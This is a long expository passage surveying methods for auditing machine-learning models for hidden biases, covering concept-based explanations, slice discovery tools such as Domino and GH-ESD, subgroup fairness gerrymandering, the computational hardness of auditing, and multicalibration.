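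An unreliable search for biases can still be worth doing if a reliable check follows it. Mikołajczyk, Grochowski and Kwasigroch (2020) did both in a study of skin cancer, *Towards explainable classifiers using the counterfactual approach*. They first clustered pictures of moles together with their heatmaps, though the clustering also grouped pictures by similar colours and textures. One cluster consisted of pictures with black frames, a by-product of the camera equipment. The researchers then added black frames to other pictures, and 22% of the predictions changed from benign to malignant.

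As with the horse tag, the edited pictures showed that the network reacted to frames, regardless of how good the clusters were. But finding nothing suspicious in the clusters would not have ruled out this bias. Mikołajczyk and colleagues would not have known to insert frames, and the network would still have reacted to them.

### Better tools and better-trained users

Automatic concept discovery should help most with unknown signals. Adebayo and colleagues briefly tested ACE's first step, which cuts pictures into pieces. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur. If the tag shares a piece with part of the background, ACE can't score the tag on its own. They still consider automatic concept discovery promising.

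The main reply to their study is that explanations contain more information than people can see. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) first criticise the three measures. The values depend on the kind of explanation, so they can't be used to compare heatmaps with concept scores. They also don't show when an explanation is worthless. In an artificial example, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.996 on the second measure and ideal heatmaps scored 0.991.

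Cardozo and colleagues replaced the human observer with a program. For each planted signal, they trained 100 biased and 100 clean networks to recognise simple shapes. The program learned from the explanations of 70 networks of each kind which ones came from biased networks, and then had to judge explanations from the other 30 of each. Guessing would give 50%:

| Planted signal | Heatmaps | Training examples | Concepts |
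|---|---|---|---|
| Square, first set of shapes | 80% | 89% | 72% |
| Stripe, first set | 83% | 88% | 71% |
| Noise, first set | 72% | 80% | 74% |
| Square, second set | 100% | 68% | 60% |
| Stripe, second set | 99.6% | 87% | 72% |
| Noise, second set | 98.7% | 70% | 57% |

The heatmaps in the second set came from pictures that had no planted signal and belonged to other classes. A person would see nothing unusual in these heatmaps, but the program was right at least 98% of the time. So a bias seems to leave traces throughout a network, even where it has no obvious effect.

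This result is good evidence against the claim that explanations contain no information about unknown signals, but it doesn't yet give an auditor a way to search for unknown biases. The program needed 140 labelled networks, half of which had the bias it was looking for, and anyone who can train those already knows the bias. A program that learned from many planted biases and then recognised a new one would be much more useful, but these experiments don't test that.

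Another reply is that the wrong people took the test. Of the 200 participants, 51 were machine-learning researchers or practitioners, and 52 had no familiarity with the field. Expertise in the model's subject may matter more than expertise in machine learning. When Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to a model that grades eye disease in diabetics, they found that one kind of aneurysm counted towards the grade "mild", although doctors associate it with a more serious stage. The model often graded mild cases too high. The doctor they consulted understood the problem at once and wanted the model to give the aneurysms less weight.

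That is a strong case for involving experts, but the researchers had already put the aneurysms on the list. A radiologist would also know immediately that a hospital tag has nothing to do with a child's age. But in the experiments of Adebayo and colleagues, an expert could recognise the problem only after seeing a tagged picture or finding the tag on the list.

Researchers can also build the explanation into the model. In *Attri-Net*, Sun, Woerner and colleagues (2024) designed a network for chest X-rays that draws a map of the evidence for each disease and classifies the picture from that map alone. The average map for a disease and the weights of the last step serve as the explanation for the whole class. To test whether this explanation can expose a bias, they wrote "CXR-ROOM1" on half of the training pictures that showed an enlarged heart. They report that the class-level explanation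 revealed that the network used the text as a shortcut. On one large collection of ordinary X-rays, the network was about as accurate as a standard one (AUROC 0.873 compared with 0.875).

The average here covers all the training data, so an engineer doesn't have to pick a tagged picture. But averages suit this tag especially well because it was a common, fixed mark. A rare mark, or one that moved around, would leave a much fainter trace. The approach also requires training a new model, so it can't be used on a model that a hospital has already bought.

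### Searches from 2025 and 2026

Recent work mostly tries to produce concepts that already have a name or a direction in the network, so that developers can act on them. *ConceptScope* (2025) uses the features of a sparse autoencoder. On three standard datasets in which each class goes with a misleading attribute, such as a type of background, it identified these attributes much better than earlier methods. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) looks for suspicious directions in a trained network without using labels for the bias. Suppressing these directions substantially improved accuracy for the worst-performing group in pictures of birds and celebrities.

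All these collections have biases that researchers have known about for years. The tests show that a program can rediscover a bias without being told about it, which TCAV can't do. But nobody has a complete list of the biases, so the tests can't show how many others the program missed.

The results for skin lesions in *S²COPE* (2026) are closer to real use. In a collection of nearly 30,000 pictures, coloured patches often appear next to benign lesions. Without any information about the patches, the program produced concepts such as "orange circular marker" and "green circular patch". Filtering by these concepts removed 83.4% of the pictures with patches, and 95.5% of the removed pictures contained one.

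The researchers then pasted patches next to malignant lesions that the model had classified correctly. This made the original model wrong in 74.9% of cases, and the model retrained on the filtered data wrong in 59.9%, so the bias was much easier to find than to remove. The researchers, not the program, chose which concepts to filter out. They used labels for the patches, though a doctor could probably have made the same choice from the concepts' names.

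*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) also tries to automate this judgement. It maps how the concepts in an image model feed into each other, and calls a concept spurious if the model relies on it for a class but the two rarely occur together in an unbiased environment. It gives examples for freight cars and hummingbirds. The difficulty is deciding which environment counts as unbiased. Basketballs and jerseys go together at professional games but not in driveways, so whether the jersey is spurious depends on which setting is treated as normal.

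Programs that learn concepts can pick up biases of their own. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes a system trained on dashcam pictures whose concepts mostly captured the background and ignored red lights, so an auditor reading them would have got a poor idea of what matters on a road.

Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, avoid looking inside the model altogether. They study models that score how well a picture matches a text, which people use to search collections of photographs. Another model writes a caption for every picture, and a program extracts the things the captions mention. It then compares how often each thing appears in the top results for a search term and in the whole collection:

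$$\Delta = \text{share in top results} - \text{share in whole collection}$$

In a search for "person" in a collection of faces, one model's top results overrepresented Asian women by 18.7 percentage points compared with their share of the collection, and smiling faces by 12.3 points. Of 15 such associations that could be checked in a second collection, 14 went in the same direction, which suggests that they come from the models and not just from the first set of pictures.

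The captions don't have to be accurate. If the captioning model mentions a smile in 60% of the pictures that have one and in 10% of those that don't, a true difference of 20 points shrinks to 10 on average, but its direction stays the same:

$$\Delta_{\text{observed}} = (0.6 - 0.1) \times \Delta_{\text{true}}$$

Parent and colleagues prove this for any captioning model that does better than chance. The proof assumes the error rates are the same in the top results as elsewhere. If the captioning model detects smiles more reliably in bright photographs, and the search model ranks bright photographs higher, smiles could seem overrepresented when only bright photographs are.

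This method can find a concept such as smiles without anyone suspecting it beforehand. It covers only what the captions mention in at least ten pictures, and a caption is more likely to mention a smile or a black shirt than a slightly blurred background. In the study by Adebayo and colleagues, heatmaps and TCAV failed to reveal such a background even when the researchers tested for it.

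## Finding subpopulations and data slices automatically

An explanation that reports averages, such as a partial dependence plot, can hide effects that cancel. Suppose a bank's model uses age, which raises the score of 900 applicants by 0.1 and lowers the score of 100 others by 0.9. The average effect is

$$\frac{900 \times 0.1 - 100 \times 0.9}{1000} = 0$$

even though age changes everyone's score. If the bank ignores the signs, the average is 0.18. That at least shows that the model uses age, but it is nearly twice the effect on most applicants and only a fifth of the effect on the 100 whose scores fall.

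An auditor who knew who the 100 were could solve the problem by taking a separate average for each of the two groups. Researchers have developed programs that look for such groups in the data. Some programs group people by how the model reaches its decisions about them, while others look for groups for which the model makes unusually many mistakes.

### Sorting people by their explanations

*Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues, 2019) describes global attribution mapping (GAM), developed at the bank Capital One and Columbia University. Like SpRAy, GAM clusters local explanations, but it works on tables of data and compares how the factors rank for each person.

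GAM starts with an attribution for every person, from a method such as LIME. It drops the signs and converts the scores into shares of their total. In the invented loan model, Ana's debts cost her nothing and Ben's cost him 40 points. A third applicant, Carla, earns €30,000, owes €35,000 and has also been in her job for two years, so her debts cost her 80 points. Their shares are:

| | Income | Debts | Years in job |
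|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 86% | 0% | 14% |
| Ben | 55% | 36% | 9% |
| Carla | 25% | 67% | 8% |

GAM then measures a distance between every two people. One of its two formulas looks at each pair of factors $i$ and $j$:

$$d = \sum_{i<j} w_i\, w_j\, I_{ij}$$

$I_{ij}$ is 1 if the two people rank factors $i$ and $j$ in opposite orders and 0 otherwise, and $w_i$ is the product of the two people's shares for factor $i$. Ben and Carla differ only in whether income or debts come first, so their distance is (0.55 × 0.25) × (0.36 × 0.67), or about 0.033.

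The weights keep unimportant factors from affecting the result much, but because Ana's share for debts is zero, they also make her distance from both Ben and Carla zero, even though those two are 0.033 apart. GAM would therefore group Ben with Ana, who got the loan, before grouping him with Carla, who like him was refused because of debts. The other formula, which uses squared differences in rank, also puts Ben much closer to Ana (0.013) than to Carla (0.38). GAM also drops the signs, so if five years in a job raise an employee's score by 25 points and lower a seasonal worker's by 25, it treats the two effects as the same.

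To form the groups, GAM picks $K$ people at random as centres and assigns everyone else to the nearest centre. It then replaces each centre with the group member who has the smallest total distance to the others, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. This gives $K$ typical explanations, each belonging to a real person, and the number of people each one covers.

### Tests on simulated data, mushrooms and people

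Ibrahim and colleagues first simulated data with two factors, A and B. For half of the cases only A predicted the right answer, and for the other half only B did. They trained a small network on these data and ran GAM on 2,000 test cases, using LIME for the attributions. GAM found one group of 953 cases in which A had 93% of the importance and another of 1,047 in which B had 95%. When they made A the useful factor in three quarters of the cases, the groups had 1,436 and 564 members, again close to the true split.

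These good results depended on LIME. With another attribution method, integrated gradients, the groups had 610 and 1,390 members, matching neither of the true splits. With a third, DeepLIFT, the groups varied greatly with the "baseline", a neutral input that the researcher has to choose for the method to use as a comparison.

Ibrahim and colleagues also tried GAM on a network trained to recognise poisonous mushrooms. On average, seven of the ten most important features in GAM's explanations matched those of a separate tree-based model. This is a weak check because, as they point out, two equally accurate models can use different features. The groups seem less stable than the list of features. In one version of the paper, using DeepLIFT attributions, spore colour is the most important feature for 54% of the mushrooms. In the conference version, odour comes first in all three groups.

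For the user study, Ibrahim and colleagues trained a network on credit applications with seven useful factors and three columns of random numbers. They removed the factors' names, showed GAM's bar charts to 55 online workers and asked which three factors to drop. The workers picked the random ones in 94% of cases. In a second survey, 55 credit-modelling practitioners split almost evenly between preferring GAM, preferring an older method that selects a few varied local explanations, and having no preference.

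So people can read GAM's charts, but nobody tested whether they would notice a model treating one group unfairly. Whether they notice may also depend on the chart's design. In studies with 818 people, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) found that the way a chart presents local explanations changes how much bias people perceive (*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*).

### The number of groups decides who is visible

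With $K = 1$, GAM would explain the bank's model with the attribution of one typical applicant, almost certainly one of the 900 whom age helps. The explanation can also represent the other 100 only if $K$ is at least 2.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest choosing $K$ by the silhouette score, which is high when data points resemble their own group much more than other groups. On a classic dataset of measurements from three iris species, the score was 0.65 for two groups, 0.95 for three and 0.78 for four. The three groups matched the species except for one flower. The score worked very well here, but the species are about equally common.

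A small group has little influence on the clustering, just as it has little influence on a score that averages over everyone. Suppose 900 applicants are at an average distance of 0.10 from their centre, while ten others, whose postcode decides everything, are at a distance of 1. Giving the ten their own centre would reduce the total distance by at most 10. Splitting the 900 into two groups with an average distance of 0.08 would reduce it by 18. If the auditor allows one more group, the program will split the 900, and the ten will stay hidden. A much larger $K$ would separate them, but the auditor would have many more explanations to read.

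### Domino searches for mistakes

If the data include the right answers, a program can search for slices in which a model is less accurate. In tables, it can try combinations of column values, such as "under 25 and self-employed". Images have no such columns. For example, a network that detects collapsed lungs may fail on X-rays without a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition, but usually nobody has recorded which X-rays show one.

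*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) presents a program that finds such slices and describes them in words. The program first turns every picture into a list of numbers, using a network such as CLIP that was trained on pictures and their captions. CLIP also turns text into such lists, and gives a picture a list close to those of the words that describe it.

Domino then sorts the pictures into groups with a mixture model, which assumes that each group has its own typical pictures, correct labels and predictions. The probability that group $j$ produced a particular picture is proportional to

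$$P(j)\; P(z \mid j)\; P(y \mid j)^{\gamma}\; P(\hat{y} \mid j)^{\gamma}$$

where $z$ is the picture's list of numbers, $y$ its correct label and $\hat{y}$ the prediction of the model under examination. Suppose two groups of collapsed lungs look alike, but the examined model misses 10% of one and 80% of the other. A missed picture fits the second group eight times better. With Domino's usual setting, $\gamma = 10$, this factor becomes $8^{10}$, or about a billion. A high $\gamma$ thus produces groups with similar mistakes, while a low one produces groups of pictures that look alike. Domino fits 25 groups and keeps those whose predictions differ most from the correct labels.

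To describe a group, Domino averages its lists of numbers and subtracts the average for the whole class. It then compares the result with thousands of phrases and returns the best match. Suppose the first number stands for "bird" and the second for "night". If a group of missed birds has the average (5, 4), the word "bird" fits it best. Subtracting the average for all birds, (5, 1), leaves (0, 3), which fits "night".

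### A third of the slices found

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 test cases built from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each case contained a model and at least one known slice on which the model was at least 10 percentage points less accurate. Domino found the slice in 36% of the cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

They also checked how often Domino's first phrase, or one of its first ten, was the exact name of the slice or a synonym. The abstract gives 35% for the first phrase. The table shows the results for photographs by the reason for the lower accuracy, with the number of settings of each type across all three kinds of data:

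| Type of slice | Settings | Name ranked first | Name in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare in the training data | 202 | 34.7% | 57.4% |
| Breaks a correlation in the training data | 706 | 41.0% | 55.4% |
| Many wrong labels | 327 | 39.0% | 48.7% |

Domino found only a third of the labelled slices, but that figure may understate how useful it is. A trained model can have other weaknesses that nobody labelled, and the score doesn't include any of those that Domino finds. Still, an auditor can't rely on Domino to find any particular slice. Rare slices were generally the hardest to find.

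The second type is closest to a spurious correlation, and a much simpler method did better on it than Domino's mixture model. This method groups pictures by correct label and prediction, such as "collapsed lung, classified as healthy". If a network relies on chest drains to detect collapsed lungs, most pictures in that group will lack one. A person still has to notice what is missing, so Domino's descriptions may help even where its grouping doesn't. The method in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) has since found slices more accurately than Domino on a public set of Domino's test settings.

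### What people make of a slice

Someone has to work out what the pictures in a slice have in common before the slice can explain anything. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people get this right. They trained a network to recognise objects in everyday photographs and had 15 computer science students examine 60 groups of pictures. Twenty groups came from Domino, 20 from a similar program called PlaneSpot, and 20 were random selections of the network's mistakes.

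For each group, a student saw 20 pictures and wrote down where the network might be failing, such as "broccoli on pizza". Johnson and colleagues then looked for other pictures that fitted the description. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the network's accuracy on these was at least 20 percentage points lower than on the object in general:

| Source of the pictures | Correct hypotheses |
|---|---|
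| Random mistakes | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

Only the difference between Domino and the random mistakes was statistically significant. The percentages also leave out 44 of the 180 hypotheses because the researchers found too few matching pictures for them. Some of these may have been about rare groups, which are especially hard to check in any other way.

A clear pattern in the pictures did not make a hypothesis more likely to be right. When at least 15 of the 20 pictures matched the student's description, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses from the two programs. This is probably because the programs select mistakes. Suppose a network misses 10% of trains in snow and 10% of all other trains. A program could still fill a slice with 20 missed trains in snow, and anyone looking at it would wrongly conclude that the network does worse in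 snow.

Students also interpreted the same pictures differently. Three students examined each slice. All three gave the same explanation for only 25% of the slices from Domino and PlaneSpot, and they gave three different explanations for 30%. Johnson and colleagues suggest letting people test their ideas immediately on new pictures, especially pictures that might contradict them.

### Language models propose the slices

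Newer methods often reverse the order. A language model first proposes where a model might fail, and a program then checks each proposal. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from Apple, did this for networks that locate objects in photographs. Some proposals, such as "bicycle at night", came from a language model's general knowledge, and others came from descriptions of pictures in the data. A second model estimated how well each object fitted each proposal. The program kept a proposal if mistakes became more frequent as the fit improved. It kept "dumpsters that visually resemble trucks" but rejected "very distant cars" because the errors for that proposal showed no consistent trend.

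For the test, three experts defined 21 slices on which common object detectors fail, and annotators spent 1,500 hours marking examples of these and of similar slices for another task. With GH-ESD, an average of 73% of the ten objects that best fitted a proposed slice belonged to the matching expert slice. The best earlier method, HiBug2, which searches combinations of descriptive tags, reached 63%. GH-ESD also needed far fewer proposals. Its 102 proposed slices covered 90% of the experts' slices, and 74% of the proposals were relevant. HiBug2's 3,666 combinations covered 71%, and 36% were relevant.

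Zhang and colleagues also tried their method on older collections with known spurious correlations. These include birds on misleading backgrounds (Waterbirds), faces in which hair colour goes with sex (CelebA) and objects in misleading surroundings (NICO++). They compared it with Domino and with *LADDER* (2024), which also uses language to find slices. The table shows the share of the top ten pictures that belonged to the known slice:

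| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 100% | 90% | 24–27% |
| LADDER | 86% | 85% | 32–54% |
| GH-ESD | 100% | 100% | 64–69% |

This is progress, particularly on the hardest collection. But in Apple's own test, the researchers replaced every prediction outside the experts' slices with the correct answer, so the program was never tested with errors outside those slices. The language model that proposed slices also judged which of them were relevant. Most of the success came from that model's general knowledge, which alone produced proposals that reached 62%, compared with 21% for proposals from the data. An auditor looking for something as unexpected as a copyright tag on horse photographs depends on proposals from the data.

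The slices can help developers repair a model. After finding that a detector often missed bicycles partly hidden by a person, Zhang and colleagues gave such pictures more weight in further training. The detector's average precision for bicycles rose to 33.6%, compared with 28.6% after ordinary further training.

Researchers have also applied slice discovery to text. *BehaviorBox* (2025) looks for kinds of text on which one language model does better than another. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) study classifiers of toxic comments. Their program chooses examples and asks a person whether they belong to the same slice. On several slices, this worked well when the person answered for only 2% to 10% of the examples.

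### Slices that arise by chance

A program that examines many groups will find some with high error rates by luck. To screen these out, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) start with a list of properties an auditor wants to test, such as "the question is long", in *Measurement Under Selection*. They shuffle each property's yes-or-no labels among the questions to see how large a difference in error rates can arise by chance. If the difference with the real labels is clearly larger, the property must then show a difference of at least 10 percentage points, in the same direction, on questions they had set aside.

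In a test with a difficulty built in on purpose, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 had to find codes in linked tables. It was wrong 65% of the time when it had to follow a chain of three tables from a project to its code, and 7.5% of the time when one table was enough. The procedure confirmed this pattern. On two public collections of questions, the search program SliceLine found groups with error rates of 55% to 57% and 85% to 93%, but none of the properties that Repantis and colleagues tested passed. In a related analysis, one property was associated with a difference of 36 percentage points in the first half of the data and only 5 in the second.

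SliceLine's groups may still be real. SliceLine combines several properties, while the researchers tested them one at a time on these collections. Their samples were also small. In simulations with samples of the same size, the new procedure confirmed real differences of 5 to 15 points less than 10% of the time. Standard statistical tests did about as well and raised fewer false alarms when there was no real difference. The most important step is to check a slice on new data, as Johnson and colleagues did.

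### Where a model fails and why

A confirmed slice shows only that a model is less accurate on those examples. Domino's three types of slice all have this lower accuracy, but they need different remedies. Developers can collect more examples of a rare group, break up a misleading correlation or correct wrong labels. If the test data also contains wrong labels, some of the model's apparent mistakes may be correct answers.

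The description of a slice can make the cause of the network's errors seem more certain than it is. A doctor who reads "collapsed lungs without a chest drain" will probably conclude that the network looks for drains, as some networks in earlier research did. But patients without a drain might also have smaller collapses that are harder to see on an X-ray. To separate the two explanations, researchers could erase the drain from some X-rays and run the network again, as others did with the horse tag.

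Descriptions from an outside model are particularly weak evidence of a cause. *CB-SLICE* (2026) argues that such a model is not connected to the internal logic of the examined model. It therefore searches the concepts that the examined model itself uses, which only works if that model was built around such concepts. For ordinary networks, avoiding an outside model can reduce accuracy. Eyuboglu and colleagues found slices of photographs much more accurately with CLIP, an outside model, than with the examined network's own activations. The gap was much smaller for slices that break a correlation, probably because a network that relies on a correlated feature, such as chest drains, has to represent it.

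### Biases that cause no mistakes

All these searches for errors can miss a bias that doesn't lower accuracy on the test data. Suppose a bank trains a model on the past decisions of loan officers who refused women more often than equally reliable men. If the test data contain the same officers' decisions, a model that copies them perfectly makes no errors on the test, so no slice has a higher error rate than the rest. The searches also miss a shortcut that works for every test picture. The copyright tag would be such a shortcut if all the horse photographs had it and no others did.

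Equal accuracy can also hide unequal treatment. A model might be wrong about 10% of men and 10% of women, but approve those men and refuse those women. A search that only compares error rates would miss this difference. Domino might find it because it separates kinds of mistakes.

Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that tools like theirs could give developers a false sense of security, and recommend ordinary tests on representative data as well. In the example of the loan officers, the labels themselves are biased, so more test data of the same kind wouldn't help. GAM doesn't use labels, so it could in principle reveal a group of applicants for whom sex, or a stand-in for it, has a large share of the importance. The auditor would still have to choose enough groups for this group to appear. Because GAM drops the signs, the auditor would also have to find out whether the factor helps or harms the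 people in the group.

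## Why no list of subgroups covers every bias

Slice-discovery programs look for groups that nobody has listed. An auditor could instead list the groups that matter, such as men, women and each ethnic group, and check that a model treats them all alike. Most statistical fairness tests work this way, but a model can pass for every listed group and still treat some combinations of those groups very badly.

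Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, illustrate this with an imaginary population of blue and green people. A classifier accepts only blue men and green women. If there are 100 people of each kind, it accepts these numbers:

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| Green | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
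| Both colours | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 200 of 400 |

A classifier can have a 50% acceptance rate for men, for women, for blue people and for green people, yet reject every blue woman and every green man. Checking sex and colour separately would not reveal this bias. Kearns and colleagues call it "fairness gerrymandering", after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party, and note that it can happen without bad intent.

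*Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (Hsu, Huang and Juba, 2024) describes a real case, *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors*. Five Black women sued the company because its seniority system disadvantaged Black women hired after 1970. The evidence did not show discrimination against women in general, and the court refused to let the plaintiffs sue specifically on behalf of Black women. The judge worried that protected classes would multiply.

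### Counting the combinations

The number of possible subgroups grows quickly with the number of facts recorded about each person. Suppose a bank records 20 yes-or-no facts about each applicant, such as "under 25" or "self-employed". To define a group, an auditor can require each fact to be true, require it to be false, or ignore it. This gives $3^{20}$ combinations, or about 3.5 billion.

To find out how often the model is wrong about one group, the auditor needs examples from that group. Hoeffding's inequality limits the risk of a misleading sample. If the true error rate is $p$ and the auditor measures $\hat p$ on $n$ random members of the group, then

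$$\Pr\left(|\hat p - p| \ge t\right) \le 2e^{-2nt^2}$$

For an estimate within 5 percentage points ($t = 0.05$) with 95% confidence, the right-hand side must be at most 0.05, so

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2 \times 0.05^2} \approx 738$$

The inequality is conservative because it holds for every possible error rate, and about half as many examples are usually enough. But every example has to come from the group. If one applicant in 10,000 belongs to the group, the auditor needs about 7.4 million random applicants to get 738 members.

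Checking many groups adds less to the cost than one might expect. With 738 examples per group, up to 5% of the estimates could be off by more than 5 points, which is 174 million groups. To be 95% sure that all 3.5 billion estimates are good at the same time, the auditor has to divide the 5% risk among them:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2 \times 3^{20}/0.05)}{2 \times 0.05^2} \approx 5{,}100$$

This is only seven times as many, because $n$ grows with the logarithm of the number of groups. The rarity of some groups is the bigger problem, since the auditor now needs 5,100 members of every group. A combination that specifies all 20 facts fits about one person in a million on average. Even if all 450 million people in the European Union applied for a loan, each combination would have only about 430 applicants on average.

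An auditor who already suspects bias involving a particular group can seek out its members instead of waiting for them to turn up in a random sample. Choosing which cases to run through the model also helps. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, developed a program that picks each query based on the earlier answers, for the kind of bias audit that New York City's Local Law 144 now requires. They also proved that any auditor needs a minimum number of queries, which depends on how complex the possible differences between the groups are.

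Another solution is to give small groups less weight. In the paper that introduced fairness gerrymandering, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, multiply the difference in treatment by the size of the group:

$$\text{unfairness}(g) = \Pr(g) \times \left|\text{acceptance rate overall} - \text{acceptance rate in } g\right|$$

Blue women are a quarter of the population and their acceptance rate is 50 points below average, so their unfairness is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. With this measure, the amount of data an auditor needs grows only in proportion to the number of attributes. But a group that makes up one in 10,000 people can't score above 0.0001, even if the model rejects every member. Hsu and colleagues call this weighting by group size a "concession" to the difficulty of measuring small groups.

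A program that checks a million groups per second would take about an hour to cover all combinations of 20 attributes, and about 385,000 years for 40 attributes.

### Auditing is as hard as learning

A faster program would have to find the worst-treated group without checking every group. Kearns and colleagues prove that this is essentially as hard as the well-known problem of weak agnostic learning. In that problem, a program receives examples with yes-or-no labels and a family of simple rules. If some rule in the family predicts the labels noticeably better than chance, the program has to find one that also does better than chance, though perhaps by less. "Agnostic" means that the labels don't have to follow any of the rules exactly.

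The two problems are connected because we can treat the model's decisions as the labels and each group as a rule for predicting them. Suppose the model accepts half of all applicants, and a group with a share $\alpha$ of the population has an acceptance rate $\beta$ above the average. If we guess "accepted" for every member and "refused" for everyone else, the probability of being right is

$$\frac{1}{2} + 2\alpha\beta$$

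For blue men, $\alpha$ is 0.25 and $\beta$ is 0.5, so the guess is right 75% of the time and wrong only about green women. A guess based on sex alone or colour alone is right half the time. So any large group with unusual treatment gives us a rule that is more accurate than chance, and any rule that is more accurate than chance picks out a group with unusual treatment.

Computer scientists had already shown that weak agnostic learning is hard even for simple families, such as conditions joined by "and", or weighted sums of attributes compared with a threshold. Auditing these families is therefore hard too. Under standard assumptions, no program can always find a badly treated group in time that grows only moderately (as a polynomial) with the size of the problem.

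The theorem shows only that some sets of data defeat any fast program, and a bank's data may not be among them. It also doesn't apply to a list short enough to check group by group. Programs that learn from data routinely do well on problems that are hard in the worst case. Kearns and colleagues show that the link between learning and auditing holds for each data distribution separately, so if a learning program works on the bank's data, it can also audit the bank's model.

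But when such a program finds nothing, the auditor can't tell whether the model is fair or the search failed. Hsu and colleagues criticise earlier work for relying on searches that offer no guarantee even in principle. They add that commercial optimisation software doesn't solve the problem, because some of the shortcuts it uses for speed can make it wrongly report that no harmed group exists.

Hsu and colleagues therefore asked whether an audit could come with a guarantee if the attributes follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. They studied groups defined by a weighted sum of attributes above a threshold. If the threshold always splits the population in half, their program finds a nearly worst-treated group in polynomial time for any fixed accuracy. Other researchers have developed tests for whether real data are close enough to a normal distribution for such guarantees to hold. But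 for arbitrary thresholds, Hsu and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time program can guarantee anything useful, assuming that a problem used in cryptography is as hard as most experts believe.

Under a similar assumption, *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, 2026) shows that even in the favourable case, no polynomial-time program can reach the required accuracy if it becomes slightly stricter as the number of attributes grows. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, which holds the required accuracy fixed.

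### A learner and an auditor take turns

Kearns and colleagues accept an imperfect search and build it into the training of a classifier. Two programs, a learner and an auditor, play a game. In each round, the learner trains a classifier to be as accurate as possible, with penalties for unfairness to the groups found so far. The auditor then uses linear regression to look for the group that the classifiers so far, taken together, treat most unequally. The final model picks one of these classifiers at random for each decision, so two identical applicants may get different answers.

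They tried this on data about 1,994 communities in the United States. The task was to predict which communities are among the 30% with the most violent crime. They considered every group that can be defined by a weighted sum of 18 attributes, most of which concern race. They measured unfairness by differences in the false positive rate, which is the share of low-crime communities that the classifier labels as high-crime.

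With no fairness requirement, the classifier was wrong about 12% of the time, and the worst group the auditor found had an unfairness of about 0.026. Kearns and colleagues could reduce this to less than 0.005 by accepting an error rate of 16%. For a group that makes up a tenth of the population, that would shrink a gap from 26 percentage points to less than 5. Removing all the unfairness the auditor could find raised the error rate to about 21%.

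They also compared the method with an older one that equalises false positives only for single attributes. On three of four datasets, the older method left much more unfairness in the subgroups, so fairness gerrymandering also happens with real data. On the fourth, which covers law students, the older method made the subgroups almost as fair as the newer one did.

The method didn't always behave as the theory predicts. On the income data, the game had not converged after about 180,000 rounds, though it still produced some useful compromises between accuracy and fairness. Kearns and colleagues measured everything on the training data, so the figures don't show how fair the classifiers would be to people outside that data.

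All the unfairness figures are lower bounds, because the auditor may have missed a worse group. To see whether it had, Kearns and colleagues reduced the crime data to two protected attributes, the percentages of white and of black residents, and checked 400 groups one by one. At first, the classifier gave more false positives for mostly white communities. By the seventh round, the correction had overshot and mostly black communities had more. After about 1,300 rounds, the largest unfairness in any of the 400 groups had fallen from 0.028 to less than 0.0028. This result is encouraging, but the check is possible only when there are few enough groups to list.

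### Accurate predictions for every group in a family

In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) ask for accurate predictions for every group instead of equal treatment. Their starting point is calibration. A risk score is calibrated if, among patients with a score of 30%, about 30% really do fall ill again. But a score can be calibrated overall and wrong for everyone, as in this invented hospital:

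| Patients with a score of 30% | Number | Fell ill again | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 70 | 500 | 100 | 20% |
| 70 and over | 500 | 200 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |

Multicalibration requires calibration for every group $S$ in a family chosen in advance. For every score $v$, the average outcome among members of $S$ with that score has to be close to $v$:

$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}[\,y \mid i \in S,\; x_i = v\,] - v\,\right| \le \alpha$$

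Here $x_i$ is person $i$'s score, $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not, and $\alpha$ is the permitted error. The groups may overlap, and the family can be very large, such as all combinations of four attributes or all small decision trees.

To do this, a program starts with any model and looks for a group and a score where the prediction is too far off. In the example, it would raise the older patients' score to 40% and lower the younger patients' score to 20%. It then looks for the next mistake. Each correction brings the scores closer to the true probabilities, so the process must end. The guarantee then covers every group in the family above a minimum size, including groups that nobody thought to check individually.

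Unlike the fairness that Kearns and colleagues aim for, multicalibration hardly reduces accuracy, because it only removes errors. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues defend removing only errors with an example of two cities. A forecaster gives every day an 80% chance of rain in one city and a 20% chance in the other, and it rains on eight days out of ten in the first and two out of ten in the second. The mayor of the rainy city could object that its sunny days got a much gloomier forecast than the other city's sunny days, but nobody could have known beforehand which days would be sunny.

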